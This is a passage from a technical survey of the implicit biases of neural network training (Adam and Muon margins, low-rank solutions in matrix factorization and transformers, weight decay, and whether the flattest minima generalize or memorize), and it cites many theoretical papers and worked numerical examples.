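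The frozen divisors can change which function training selects. On the two-feature data, divisors in the ratio 1 to 3 give the weights (0.25, 0.25), and divisors in the ratio 3 to 1 give about (0.04, 0.32). These numbers only illustrate the norm, since a linear model would enter this regime only if its learning rate grew faster than √t. For a chain of single weights, Gronich and Vardi construct data sets of two examples on which changing only the initialization can move the limit to any direction within a wide region, so no fixed penalty describes Adam's preference in such chains. In wider linear networks, they rule out every convex penalty, including the square of any norm.

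These theorems leave out the small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to its divisors to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum and should favor the ℓ2 margin. In tests that included the constant, three-layer ReLU networks trained with faster-decaying learning rates still had larger ℓ∞ margins when training stopped, at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ or after a million steps. The margin Adam favors therefore depends on the stage of training as well as the learning rate schedule.

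### When Muon loses its spectral preference

Idealized Muon sets the nonzero singular values of each gradient matrix to 1, which is steepest descent in the spectral norm (the largest singular value). Gronich and Vardi's theorem for smooth networks also implies that, under a similarly decaying learning rate, this version approaches a KKT point for the margin relative to the largest spectral norm of any layer.

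The two-feature example carries over to matrices. If the sizes 1 and 3 are the diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 input matrix, ideal Muon gives the diagonal weights (0.25, 0.25), as sign descent did. Gradient descent minimizes the Frobenius norm, which is the ℓ2 norm of the entries, and gives (0.1, 0.3).

Real implementations only approximate the ideal update. They divide the gradient by its norm plus a constant ε, usually 10⁻⁷, and then apply a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that on separable data, a linear classifier trained this way ends up maximizing the Frobenius margin, as it would under gradient descent. When the gradient is much smaller than ε, the singular values are still tiny after the division. The polynomial multiplies values near zero by about 3.4445, so five applications multiply them all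 by about 485. The update is then a multiple of the gradient and no longer equalizes the singular values.

This result describes the very end of training. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the update becomes nearly proportional to the gradient only when the gradient's norm falls below about 10⁻¹⁰. For the logistic loss and inputs of norm 1, the theorem also requires a step size below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, far smaller than anyone would use. A language model whose loss stays well above zero never comes close to meeting these conditions.

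Removing ε alone does not restore Muon's preference for the spectral margin. Wu and colleagues find cases where Muon, run with a fixed number of polynomial steps, ends up maximizing neither margin. They recover the spectral margin by letting the number of steps grow logarithmically during training. With the usual fifth-degree polynomial, this also requires ε to shrink along with the gradient.

### In what sense is a large margin simple?

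The case for large margins rests on generalization bounds, as the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains. A standard bound for linear classifiers runs as follows. Let R be the largest norm of any input, and fix a margin γ before looking at the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every w satisfies

error on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 2R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

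The number of weights does not appear in the bound. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a classifier whose margin is as large as R has an error of at most 0.10. If the margin is a tenth of R, the bound is 0.67, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of guessing at random between two classes.

A large margin, like flatness, lets the weights be stated in fewer bits because they need less precision. If w has norm 1, changing it by less than γ/R leaves every training example on the correct side of the boundary. In the PAC-Bayes formula, the KL term measures the information needed to state the weights. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero and Q is a Gaussian of the same width centred on a multiple of w, a KL term of about 2.7(R/γ)² nats is enough for Q to misclassify each training example at most 1% of the time. This is 2.7 nats when the margin equals R and about 270 when it is a tenth of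 R, regardless of the number of weights.

So a large-margin classifier is simple in two of the seven senses, because its weights have a small norm and take few bits to describe. In ReLU networks, a large margin is also somewhat connected to smoothness in the input. Lyu and Li note that the normalized margin is a lower bound on how far an input must move before the predicted class changes, though a margin of 10⁻³ guarantees very little.

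None of this makes the function a short program, because the bits describe only the weights on the features and not how to compute the features themselves. In the two-feature example, the first feature might be the brightness of one pixel and the second the output of a thousand-line program. Gradient descent would still give them weights of 0.1 and 0.3, because the calculation involves only their sizes. Each feature's share of the output is proportional to the square of its size, so the second contributes nine times as much as the first.

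Changes that barely affect description length can therefore reverse the preference. If we record the first feature in units ten times smaller, its size becomes 10 and its share of the output rises from 10% to 92%. If we instead include ten copies of it at its original size, the copies together supply 10/19 of the output, or about 53%. The bound is nearly the same for the three classifiers in the table (0.10, 0.11 and 0.11), because it only concerns new data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, where the features agree.

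A deep network learns its features, so their sizes are not fixed in advance. A feature's advantage then depends on how large the network can make it for a given weight norm. Features with short programs would have an advantage only if the architecture happened to let the network make them large with a small weight norm. Engineers often standardize the inputs, which removes differences of scale at the first layer. In the two-feature example, standardizing gives both features a weight of 0.5 under both gradient descent and sign descent, regardless of the length of the program that computes each feature.

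## When does gradient descent find low-rank solutions?

In the margin example with the products a₁b₁ and a₂b₂, gradient descent favored a small ℓ1 norm and ended up using only one product. When the factors are matrices, gradient descent similarly favors low rank. A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero.

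### Filling in missing entries

Theorists mostly use matrix completion, the task of recovering a matrix from some of its entries, to study gradient descent's tendency to find low-rank solutions. In movie recommendation, for example, the rows are viewers, the columns are movies, and most of the ratings are missing. The missing entries can be recovered only if the matrix has some structure, and theorists usually assume it has low rank.

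In a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, x), where x is missing, every value of x fits the known entries. If gradient descent starts from zero and updates the entries directly, x stays at 0 because the loss does not depend on it. The only rank-one completion is x = 1, which also gives the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). The norm is 2 at x = 1 and about 2.24 at x = 0.

Matrix factorization writes the matrix as a product of two matrices and trains those instead, which amounts to training a two-layer linear network. If the factors are large enough, their product can be any matrix, but gradient descent started close to zero now fills in a value close to 1.

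Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, conjectured that this holds in general: as the step size and the starting weights go to zero, gradient descent converges to the solution with the least nuclear norm. They proved it for measurements whose matrices commute, a condition that observations of single entries often violate. They also tested it on about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 movies by 943 viewers:

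| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the entries | 20,912 | 1.000 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Least nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |

Training the factors came within 6% of the least nuclear norm. Gunasekar and colleagues saw similar gaps in some simulations and allowed that these might be numerical errors or might weaken the conjecture. (Flatness can also lead to a small nuclear norm, as Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023) show in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*.)

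### Large singular values grow first

The mechanism is easiest to see when all the entries are known. Suppose that the two factors start out equal and aligned with the target matrix. Each singular value σ then evolves separately and is the square of a single weight u. If its target is σ*, its share of the loss is ¼(σ* − u²)². Gradient flow gives du/dt = u(σ* − u²), and since σ = u²,

dσ/dt = 2σ(σ* − σ).

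The factor σ on the right makes small values grow slowly. Near zero, σ grows roughly as e^(2σ*t), so a value with a larger target pulls ahead exponentially. From a start of α, the exact solution is

σ(t) = ασ* / (α + (σ* − α)e^(−2σ*t)).

With targets of 3 and 1 and a start of 0.001, the two values at time 2 are about 2.95 and 0.05, so the matrix is nearly rank one. Training the matrix directly would instead give the equation dσ/dt = σ* − σ. Both values would then cover the same fraction of the distance to their targets in the same time, reaching about 2.59 and 0.86 at time 2.

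The low rank is temporary in this example, and the smaller singular value has reached 0.96 by time 5, because the known entries require a matrix of rank two. In matrix completion, a matrix of lower rank may fit the known entries. If so, the gradient vanishes before the other singular values have grown much, and training stops at a matrix of nearly that rank. This requires a small initialization. With α = 10⁻⁶, the second singular value is only about 0.0005 when the first reaches 2.95.

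Additional layers sharpen the effect. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, prove that with N layers whose weights start out balanced, the speed of each singular value is proportional to Nσ^(2 − 2/N). The exponent is 0 for one layer, 1 for two and 4/3 for three, and it approaches 2 as layers are added. In the example, with the same start of 0.001, this gives:

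| Layers | Second singular value when the first reaches 2.95 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.004 |

In experiments on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10, Arora and colleagues found that networks with three or four layers recovered the missing entries much better than networks with two when few entries were known. All depths did well when many entries were known.

### Rank without a small norm

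The same experiments cast doubt on the conjecture about the nuclear norm. When enough entries are known, the solution with the least nuclear norm also has the lowest rank, so the two explanations predict the same result. With fewer entries the predictions differ, and Arora and colleagues found that gradient descent then reached solutions with a lower effective rank but a higher nuclear norm than the solution that minimizes the nuclear norm. Effective rank is a continuous version of rank, computed as the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after dividing them by their sum. It is 2 for two equal values and about 1.09 for the values 2.95 and 0.05.

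*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) describes a matrix completion problem in which small norm and low effective rank conflict completely. The matrix has rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is the missing entry. Its determinant is −1 for every x, so no completion has rank one, but the second singular value shrinks towards zero as x grows. A low effective rank therefore requires a huge x, which rules out a small norm.

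Gradient flow can drive the missing entry x to infinity. By the growth equation, a singular value slows down as it approaches zero and never reaches it, so the determinant of the product cannot change sign. If the determinant starts out positive, as it does half the time with the usual random starts, it must stay positive while the known entries approach 1, 1 and 0. When the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01 and the other two are about 1, x must therefore exceed about 100. As the loss goes to zero, every norm of the matrix goes to infinity, while its effective rank falls to 1. Razin and Cohen's theorem assumes balanced layers and infinitesimal steps, but they also observed the growth in ordinary gradient descent with small steps. If the target for the bottom-right entry is slightly different from zero, the norms need not diverge, but they can still end up far above the minimum.

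Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, describe what two-layer training does instead of minimizing a norm. They call the procedure greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start from the zero matrix and find the single direction in which adding a small rank-one matrix lowers the loss fastest.
2. Train with the rank limited to one until the loss stops falling.
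3. If some further direction would still lower the loss, add it, raise the limit by one and train again.

They prove that gradient flow from an infinitesimal start follows this path under conditions they expect to hold in most cases, such as there being a unique best direction at each stage. In the example with targets 3 and 1, the first value grows in the first stage and the second value grows in the next.

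This gives a counterexample to the conjecture, and nothing in it diverges. In a 4 × 4 completion problem whose known entries are 1 and 100, gradient flow finds a rank-one solution with a nuclear norm of 20,002, although a rank-two solution has a norm of 400. The procedure is greedy, so it may not always find the lowest possible rank. The result also depends on the starting scale α. Li and colleagues show that with two layers, the unwanted singular values shrink more slowly than α. In the example, they shrink as α^(2/3). With three or more layers they shrink in proportion to α, so a realistic starting scale is more likely to work, but using more than three layers adds little.

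### Features in nonlinear networks

A nonlinear function has no rank, so Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, used the features in the last layer before the output. They computed the similarity between these features for each pair of inputs and measured the effective rank of the resulting matrix. Deeper networks had lower effective rank, both at random initialization and after training to zero error. This held for ReLU, tanh and several other activation functions.

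Gradient descent may not be what causes deeper networks to find lower-rank solutions. In linear networks, Huh and colleagues found the same trend with an evolutionary algorithm, and even when they picked the best of 100,000 random networks. They conjecture that low-rank features take up a larger share of parameter space in deeper networks. This differs from the growth mechanism, which depends on the path training takes, but both could operate at once.

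Greater depth can improve or worsen a network's performance. Huh and colleagues replaced each layer of a small image classifier with a product of four linear layers, which leaves the set of possible functions unchanged. Accuracy rose from 57.0% to 63.5% on CIFAR100, a version of CIFAR10 with 100 classes. On ImageNet, using two linear layers per original layer raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the eight-layer AlexNet and 0.4 for an 18-layer network, but lowered it for a 34-layer network. Very deep ReLU networks failed to fit linear functions of high rank, which shallow networks fitted perfectly.

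Low rank can also conflict with a large margin. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) studies a simplified classifier in which the features are free parameters, and reports that training often ended at a low-rank solution even when a higher-rank one had a clearly larger normalized margin. As in matrix factorization, the rank fell with depth and rose with the scale of the starting weights.

### The part played by weight decay

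Practical networks rarely start from tiny weights, but engineers usually train them with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. For a product of two matrices, this amounts to a penalty on the product's nuclear norm, which indirectly favors low rank. Similarly, in the margin example, a small ℓ2 norm of the parameters meant a small ℓ1 norm of their products.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that the two penalties have matching local minima for any differentiable loss. They also prove that under gradient flow the difference between the penalties vanishes exponentially fast as long as the weights stay bounded, so the effect starts long before training converges. In a simple linear network, a penalty of strength λ lowers each singular value by λ and sets those below λ to zero. With λ = 1.5, target singular values of 3 and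 1 become 1.5 and 0. The same penalty on a single matrix would give 1.2 and 0.4, so the rank would stay at two.

Depth strengthens this penalty too. For a product of L matrices, the penalty becomes, up to a constant, the sum of σ^(2/L) over the singular values σ, which approaches the rank as L grows. With ten matrices, singular values of 3 and 1 contribute 1.25 and 1 to the sum, so shrinking a large value lowers the penalty much less than setting one to zero. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) uses this argument to explain why deep classifiers with weight decay can do better with features of rank about √K than with the symmetric arrangement of K classes that theorists had considered optimal.

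Stochastic training can also lead to low rank. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) predicts lower rank with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. A rough count shows why. In a fully connected layer, each example contributes a gradient of rank one, and weight decay makes old gradients negligible after about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With batches of B examples, the layer's rank is therefore at most about B/(ηλ). For B = 32, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is 640,000, far more than the width of any ordinary layer, so in practice this count alone explains little. Chen, Yi and Yang (2024) prove a much stronger result in *Towards Better Generalization*, that the weight matrix of a sufficiently trained ReLU network becomes approximately rank two. In their experiments, the low rank appeared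 only with weight decay.

That finding is compatible with matrix factorization, where small initial weights are enough to produce a low-rank solution. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) shows that each gradient step on the first layer of certain two-layer networks lies mostly in a low-dimensional subspace. Adding low-rank updates to large random weights still leaves a matrix of full rank. For the solution to be low-rank, the random weights must start small or weight decay must remove them.

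### Rank in transformers

Attention layers multiply a query matrix by a key matrix, so both routes to low rank could apply to them. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) examines the small-start route in Chronos, a forecasting model whose weights start very small, and reports that low-rank structure developed as they grew. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis that divides training from small weights into two stages. In the first stage, the query and key matrices barely change while other weights line up along a few directions. The collapse in rank happens in the second stage.

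The evidence on whether weight decay helps language models is mixed. Kobayashi and colleagues found that it substantially reduced the rank of the attention products and could make the models worse. They saw advantages in setting it separately for attention layers. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that models pretrained with more than the default decay of 0.1 learned new tasks better afterwards. They suggest that this may be partly because weight decay regularizes the attention matrices, makes features easier to separate linearly and reduces overfitting. Weight decay has other effects besides lowering rank, so neither result shows whether low rank itself helps or harms.

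Small transformers trained on arithmetic allow a closer comparison because some of them "grok", meaning they start to predict well on unseen data long after fitting the training data. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) counts the singular directions that carry 99% of a matrix's sum of squared singular values. In one feed-forward matrix, this count averaged 18 in networks that grokked and ranged from 68 to 84 in five networks that fitted all the training data but scored at most 13% on test data. The query matrix, however, had rank 4 in both groups, which reflects the architecture rather than what the networks learned. The task uses only the output at the final position, which always holds the same symbol, so each of the four attention heads needs only one query direction.

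Some networks show little preference for low rank. *The Gradient Does Not See Rank* (2026) trained a transformer that passes a matrix of intermediate results back to itself, and found final ranks of 4, 12 and 13 in three runs that differed only in their random seed. A strong preference would have led all three runs to the same low rank. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) sampled networks for high entropy instead of training them conventionally. The sampled networks had higher effective rank in their attention and feed-forward layers, which was associated with greater robustness to injected noise.

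### In what sense is low rank simple?

An m × n matrix of rank r is determined by r(m + n − r) numbers, so a low-rank matrix takes fewer numbers to specify. A 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5, for example, takes 975 instead of 10,000. If those numbers need only moderate precision, the linear map also has a shorter program.

A low-rank map can still be complex by other measures. The rank-one solution to the 4 × 4 problem has fifty times the nuclear norm of the rank-two solution, and some of its filled-in entries are 10,000, although no known entry exceeds 100. A low-rank matrix can also require a longer program than a full-rank one. The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix has full rank, but a one-line program prints it. The product of a column and a row of 1,000 random signs each has rank one, but a program that prints it typically needs about 2,000 bits.

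In nonlinear networks, we can infer even less about the function from the rank of the features. Suppose a network has memorized random binary labels for a large set of images, and its last hidden layer contains a single feature, the memorized label. Its features have rank one, but the function has no short description because it reproduces random labels. Judging by the networks that failed to grok, memorization usually leaves some weight matrices with a higher rank, but a network with low-rank features can still have memorized its labels. Huh and colleagues claim that the features are simple, but not that the function is.

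## When is the flattest solution provably simple, and when does it memorize?

The flattest interpolating solutions are provably simple in some settings, but in others at least one of them memorizes the training examples and fails on all other inputs. The outcome depends on the architecture, the data and the loss. To compare flatness with simplicity, theorists turn sharpness into a property of functions. The induced regularizer F(f) is the lowest sharpness among all parameter settings that compute the function f. Sharpness here means the trace of the Hessian H unless stated otherwise. The flattest interpolating solutions compute the functions with the smallest F among those that fit the data, so they are simple if F measures some kind of complexity.

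In the toy network, the function with slope c has F = 4|c|, so preferring flat solutions penalizes steep functions. For the earlier network with two products, w₁ = a₁b₁ and w₂ = a₂b₂, F is 4(|w₁| + 4|w₂|) when the training input is (1, 2) and 4(4|w₁| + |w₂|) when it is (2, 1). F therefore depends on the training inputs as well as the function, while the length of a program for the function doesn't depend on the training inputs.

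Most of the results rely on one formula. If the loss is the mean squared error over n examples, then at an interpolating solution

tr H = (2/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output on example i with respect to the parameters. Some papers halve the loss, which halves every value of F. The numbers below use the full mean squared error unless stated otherwise.

### Deep matrix factorization

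In their 2023 paper on deep matrix factorization, Gatmiry and colleagues study networks that multiply L matrices to form M = W_L⋯W₁. Each training example is a known matrix Aᵢ, and the network's prediction is ⟨Aᵢ, M⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. They assume that the measurements detect every rank-one matrix X about equally well. More precisely, the average of ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩² must lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the sum of X's squared entries. This is a form of the restricted isometry property. Under this condition, F(M) is within a factor of 1 ± δ of

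2L (d₀d_L)^(1/L) ‖M‖_*^(2 − 2/L),

where ‖M‖_* is the nuclear norm and M has d_L rows and d₀ columns. (The paper omits the leading 2, which corresponds to halving the loss. With two layers and 1 × 1 matrices, the formula gives the toy network's 4|c|.) The flattest solution therefore has nearly the smallest nuclear norm of all solutions that fit the data.

For two layers, the argument is short:

1. The derivatives of the prediction ⟨A, W₂W₁⟩ with respect to W₁ and W₂ are W₂ᵀA and AW₁ᵀ.
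2. Averaged over the measurements, their squared sizes are about d₀‖W₂‖² and d₂‖W₁‖², where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The trace is about twice their sum.
3. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the trace is at least about 4√(d₀d₂) ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖.
4. The product ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖ is at least the nuclear norm of W₂W₁, and suitably balanced factors make both inequalities exact.

Measurements with independent Gaussian entries satisfy the condition with high probability once n is a large enough multiple of d₀ + d_L. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this case with 600 Gaussian measurements of a 60 × 60 matrix of rank 3. By their formula, the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm would miss, on average, five sixths of the target's squared norm. Label-noise SGD, which drifts towards a lower trace once it fits the data, came close to the smallest nuclear norm and reached a low test loss in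 networks with 2 to 10 layers. SGD without label noise ended with a much higher test loss.

The theorem does not cover matrix completion, because the observed entries of a rank-one matrix can all be zero. For two layers, an exact formula by Ding and co-authors covers any measurements. In matrix completion, F is four times the nuclear norm of M with each row and column multiplied by the square root of its share of the observed entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, x), F is smallest at x = 1, the rank-one completion. For Razin and Cohen's matrix, with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), F is (4/3)√(x² + 8), which is smallest at x = 0. The two singular values are then equal, so the effective rank is as high as it can be. Gradient flow from small weights can instead drive x to infinity, which lowers the effective rank towards 1. Flatness therefore favors a small norm over a low effective rank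 in this example.

With more layers, flatness can favor full rank. Suppose the only measurement is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a symmetric M with eigenvalues σᵢ, Gatmiry and colleagues find F = 2L Σ|σᵢ|^(2 − 2/L). With three layers and a measured value of 4, the eigenvalues (4, 0) give F = 38.1 and (2, 2) give F = 30.2, so the flatter matrix is the one with full rank. Under Gaussian measurements, flatness in the same architecture favors the smallest nuclear norm, so which kind of matrix is flattest depends on the measurements.

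### Nonlinear networks that use one feature

Flatness can also lead to rank-one features in a nonlinear network. Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) study the network f(x) = Σⱼ φ(θⱼ·x), which sums the outputs of m neurons with equal weight. They assume that the activation φ either has positive first and third derivatives, as z³ + z does, or is z³. If the training inputs are linearly independent, then at every flattest solution all neurons have the same value of θⱼ·xᵢ on each training input xᵢ, so the matrix of these values has rank one.

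The trace adds up φ′(θⱼ·xᵢ)² over the neurons. Each term is a convex function of that neuron's output when φ′ and φ‴ are positive, so the trace is smallest when the neurons share the output equally. Suppose φ(z) = z³ + z and two neurons must together produce 4 on a single input of length 1, split in any way. If each produces 2, the trace is 64. If one produces all 4, the trace is about 92. Because the training inputs are linearly independent, the neurons can share the output equally on all of them at once.

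Gatmiry and colleagues also prove that label-noise SGD reaches such a solution from any starting point if its step size is small enough. The proof requires a further condition on φ, which z³ + z satisfies. ReLU satisfies neither condition on φ, since its third derivative is zero wherever it exists. In their experiments with more examples than input dimensions, a case the theorem does not cover, the neurons formed a few clusters instead of collapsing to one feature.

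Rank-one features do not rule out memorization here either. With linearly independent inputs, a single direction θ can fit any labels, so the flattest solution for random labels has rank-one features too. The trace also does not depend on any part of θⱼ perpendicular to all the training inputs. Gradient steps never change that part, so the neurons can still differ on new inputs.

### Sensitivity to the input

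Like quotient flatness, the ordinary trace limits how fast a network's output changes as its input changes. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derive a bound of the same form. Let u be the gradient of the output with respect to W₁x. The gradient with respect to the weights W₁ is then uxᵀ, and the gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀu. Combining the two expressions gives

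average of ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ ‖W₁‖² / (2 minᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²) × tr H,

where ‖W₁‖ is the largest singular value of W₁.

The flatter of two equivalent networks does not always have the tighter bound, because the bound includes the factor ‖W₁‖². In the toy network with c = 1, the squared slope is 1. The balanced solution (1, 1) gives an upper bound of 2 on it, while the much sharper (10, 0.1) gives 1.0001 because its first-layer weight is only 0.1.

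Ma and Ying found that the gradients with respect to weights and inputs were strongly correlated across different step sizes and batch sizes in networks trained on FashionMNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR10. To bound the test error, they assume, like Miyagawa, that most test inputs lie close to a training input.

### A flattest network that memorizes

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, show that small changes to an architecture can decide whether flat solutions memorize. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two, x₁x₂. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) task, and the other d − 2 numbers are irrelevant. They prove results about two-layer ReLU networks and also train them with SAM, using batches of one so that it lowers the trace:

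| Architecture | Do all flattest solutions predict well? | Does SAM find a solution that predicts well? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases in the first layer | No | No |
| Simplified BatchNorm | Yes, for certain training sets | Yes |
| Simplified LayerNorm | No | Yes |

BatchNorm divides each neuron's activation by its typical size over the training set. LayerNorm divides all the activations for one input by their joint norm. (Two section headings in the paper swap SAM's results for biases and LayerNorm, but the paper's abstract, table and plots agree with the table above.)

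A network with biases can use a separate neuron for each training example. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, gives a construction with simple weights. The neuron for example xᵢ has input weights rxᵢ, bias −r(d − 1) and output weight yᵢ/r, where r is any positive number. On xᵢ, the neuron's pre-activation is rd − r(d − 1) = r, so it contributes the correct label yᵢ. Any other input differs from xᵢ in at least one coordinate, so its inner product with xᵢ is at most d − 2. The pre-activation is then at most −r, and ReLU sets it to zero.

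This network fits any labels and outputs zero on every unseen input. With d = 30 and 100 training examples, its output is useful for only 100 of about 1.07 billion possible inputs.

Four neurons are enough to compute the correct rule, because each detects one combination of the first two coordinates. Their input weights are r(±1, ±1, 0, …, 0), their biases are −r, and their output weights are 1/r or −1/r.

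Both networks have the same trace. On each training example, exactly one neuron is active, and the squared gradient is r² + (d + 1)/r². The first term comes from the output weight and the second from the input weights and the bias. The sum is smallest at r² = √(d + 1), which gives a trace of 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3 for d = 30. Wen and colleagues prove that no interpolating network of this kind can have a lower trace, so the memorizing network and the correct one are both flattest solutions.

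The memorizing network is even flatter when measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Its examples use separate neurons, so their gradients are perpendicular and the curvature spreads evenly over 100 directions. With d = 30 and the same r, every nonzero eigenvalue is about 0.22. In the correct network, many examples share a neuron and their gradients partly line up. If the four combinations are equally common, the correct network's largest eigenvalue is at least 3.05. Full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 1 can stay near a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue there is at most 2, so it could stay near the memorizing network but not near this version of the correct one.

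The norm of the weights does distinguish the two networks. Harwani proves that at the same r, the correct network has the smaller norm once there are enough examples. Here its squared norm is about 68, compared with about 485,000 for the memorizing network. This suggests that weight decay would favor the correct rule.

Experiments on this task agreed with the theory. With d = 30 and 100 examples, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but that solution predicted new inputs much less accurately. Its test performance got worse after 4,000 passes over the data. SAM also generalized poorly with a smooth version of ReLU, for which Wen and colleagues do not prove that some of the flattest solutions memorize.

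The memorizing networks also show why Ma and Ying need the factor ‖W₁‖² in their bound. In the construction by Wen and colleagues, you can narrow the region where each neuron responds by increasing its input weights and adjusting its bias. This leaves the trace and the neuron's output at its own example unchanged, but makes the output steeper around that example. A flattest network can therefore be arbitrarily steep at the training inputs.

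### Why the architecture matters

Without biases, a neuron cannot respond to just one corner of the cube. The boundary between its active and inactive inputs passes through the origin, so it is active on at least a quarter of all possible inputs. It then adds to the trace on many training examples, and the trace is at least about 1.4√d times

Σⱼ |aⱼ| ‖wⱼ‖,

where wⱼ and aⱼ are the input and output weights of neuron j. This sum is called the path norm. The correct rule needs a trace of only 4√d, so every flattest solution has a path norm of at most about 2.8, however large d is. A small path norm limits how complicated the function can be. Wen and colleagues deduce that the expected squared error is of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors, once n exceeds a multiple of d log d. They note that Wu and Su had proved a similar result.

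With BatchNorm, reserving a neuron for one example increases the trace. If a neuron is active on only one of n examples, its average activation is small, and BatchNorm scales that one activation up to √n. Let γⱼ be the scale that BatchNorm learns for neuron j. As the first-layer weights grow, the lowest trace approaches 4 Σⱼ |γⱼaⱼ|. With 100 examples, this limit is 40 for the memorizing network and 8 for the correct one.

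The proof for BatchNorm requires a specially structured training set, but SAM also succeeded on a random one. The first-layer weights attached to the two relevant coordinates had norms of about 42.5, while those attached to any other coordinate had a norm of at most 5.65. The flat solution is simple here in the sense that it depends only weakly on the irrelevant inputs.

LayerNorm again removes the difference in trace between the two networks. When only one neuron is active, LayerNorm sets its activation to 1 however large it was, so the first-layer weights do not contribute to the trace. Both the memorizing network and the correct one then have a trace of 2, the lowest possible value. Yet SAM learned the rule almost perfectly, even when Wen and colleagues limited the size of the first-layer weights and biases. Low sharpness cannot explain why SAM learned the rule instead of memorizing, and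 Wen and colleagues leave the explanation open.

### Why the data matter

Wen and colleagues' construction with biases works for any training set in which a hyperplane can separate each input from all the others. The corners of a cube have this property because they all lie on a sphere. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for arbitrary points on the unit sphere. A two-layer network with at most one neuron per example can fit any labels between −D and D while the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the halved loss stays below 1 + (D² + 2)/n. Gradient descent with an ordinary step size could therefore remain at a memorizing solution.

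In the interior of the data, by contrast, any hyperplane through a central point leaves many examples on each side, so a neuron that bends the function there must respond to many examples. A limit on sharpness then limits the neuron's weights. Liang and colleagues use this to derive bounds for every network whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η, whether or not it fits the data exactly. The bounds weaken as the data concentrate near a sphere.

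If the inputs lie in a few m-dimensional balls, the gap between training and test loss is at most of order n^(−1/(2m + 4)), up to logarithmic factors. The exponent depends on m rather than on the number of input coordinates, but the bound shrinks slowly as the data grows. Even for m = 2, halving it takes about 256 times as much data.

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, consider multi-index models, in which the label depends on only a few directions in the input space, much as the XOR label depends on only two coordinates. Their inputs are Gaussian and their networks have two layers without biases. For ReLU networks whose hidden weight vectors have length 1, they find that the lowest trace reachable by rescaling neurons is of order √d Σⱼ|aⱼ|, which is again √d times the path norm.

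They prove that an interpolating network whose hidden weights are nearly perpendicular to the relevant directions is at least about √n times sharper than the flattest solutions, where n is the number of training examples. Rescaling cannot remove the difference. They also prove that the test loss of the flattest solutions falls as a power of n, provided the label noise and the approximation error are smaller than 1/√(mn), where m is the number of hidden neurons. With 500 examples and 5,000 neurons, that limit is about 0.0006.

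These guarantees hold with high probability for one network at a time, which Vardhan and colleagues list as a limitation. In effect, the guarantees cover hidden weights chosen independently of the training data, whereas a memorizing network's weights depend on that data. The theory assumes as many examples as input dimensions, and d Gaussian inputs in d dimensions are almost surely linearly independent. For each input, there is therefore a direction whose inner product is positive with that input and negative with all the others. A neuron along this direction responds only to that training example, even without a bias. A network of such neurons can reach the lowest possible trace, by the same argument as for XOR. On a new input, many of these neurons can be active at once and produce a large error.

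Vardhan and colleagues argue that Gaussian data also rule out the XOR counterexample for networks with biases, because the inputs would not all be corners of their convex hull. This argument fails when the inputs are linearly independent, since such points are always corners of their convex hull. Their theorems therefore show that sharpness can distinguish relevant from irrelevant features when the features do not come from the training sample, but not that every flattest solution predicts well.

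In their experiments with randomly chosen hidden weights, the flattest solution predicted well with every activation function they tested when the target was a sum of functions of five directions. It did not predict well when the network used ReLU and the target was a ReLU function of a single direction, or when the target was too complicated for the network to approximate.

### Why the loss matters

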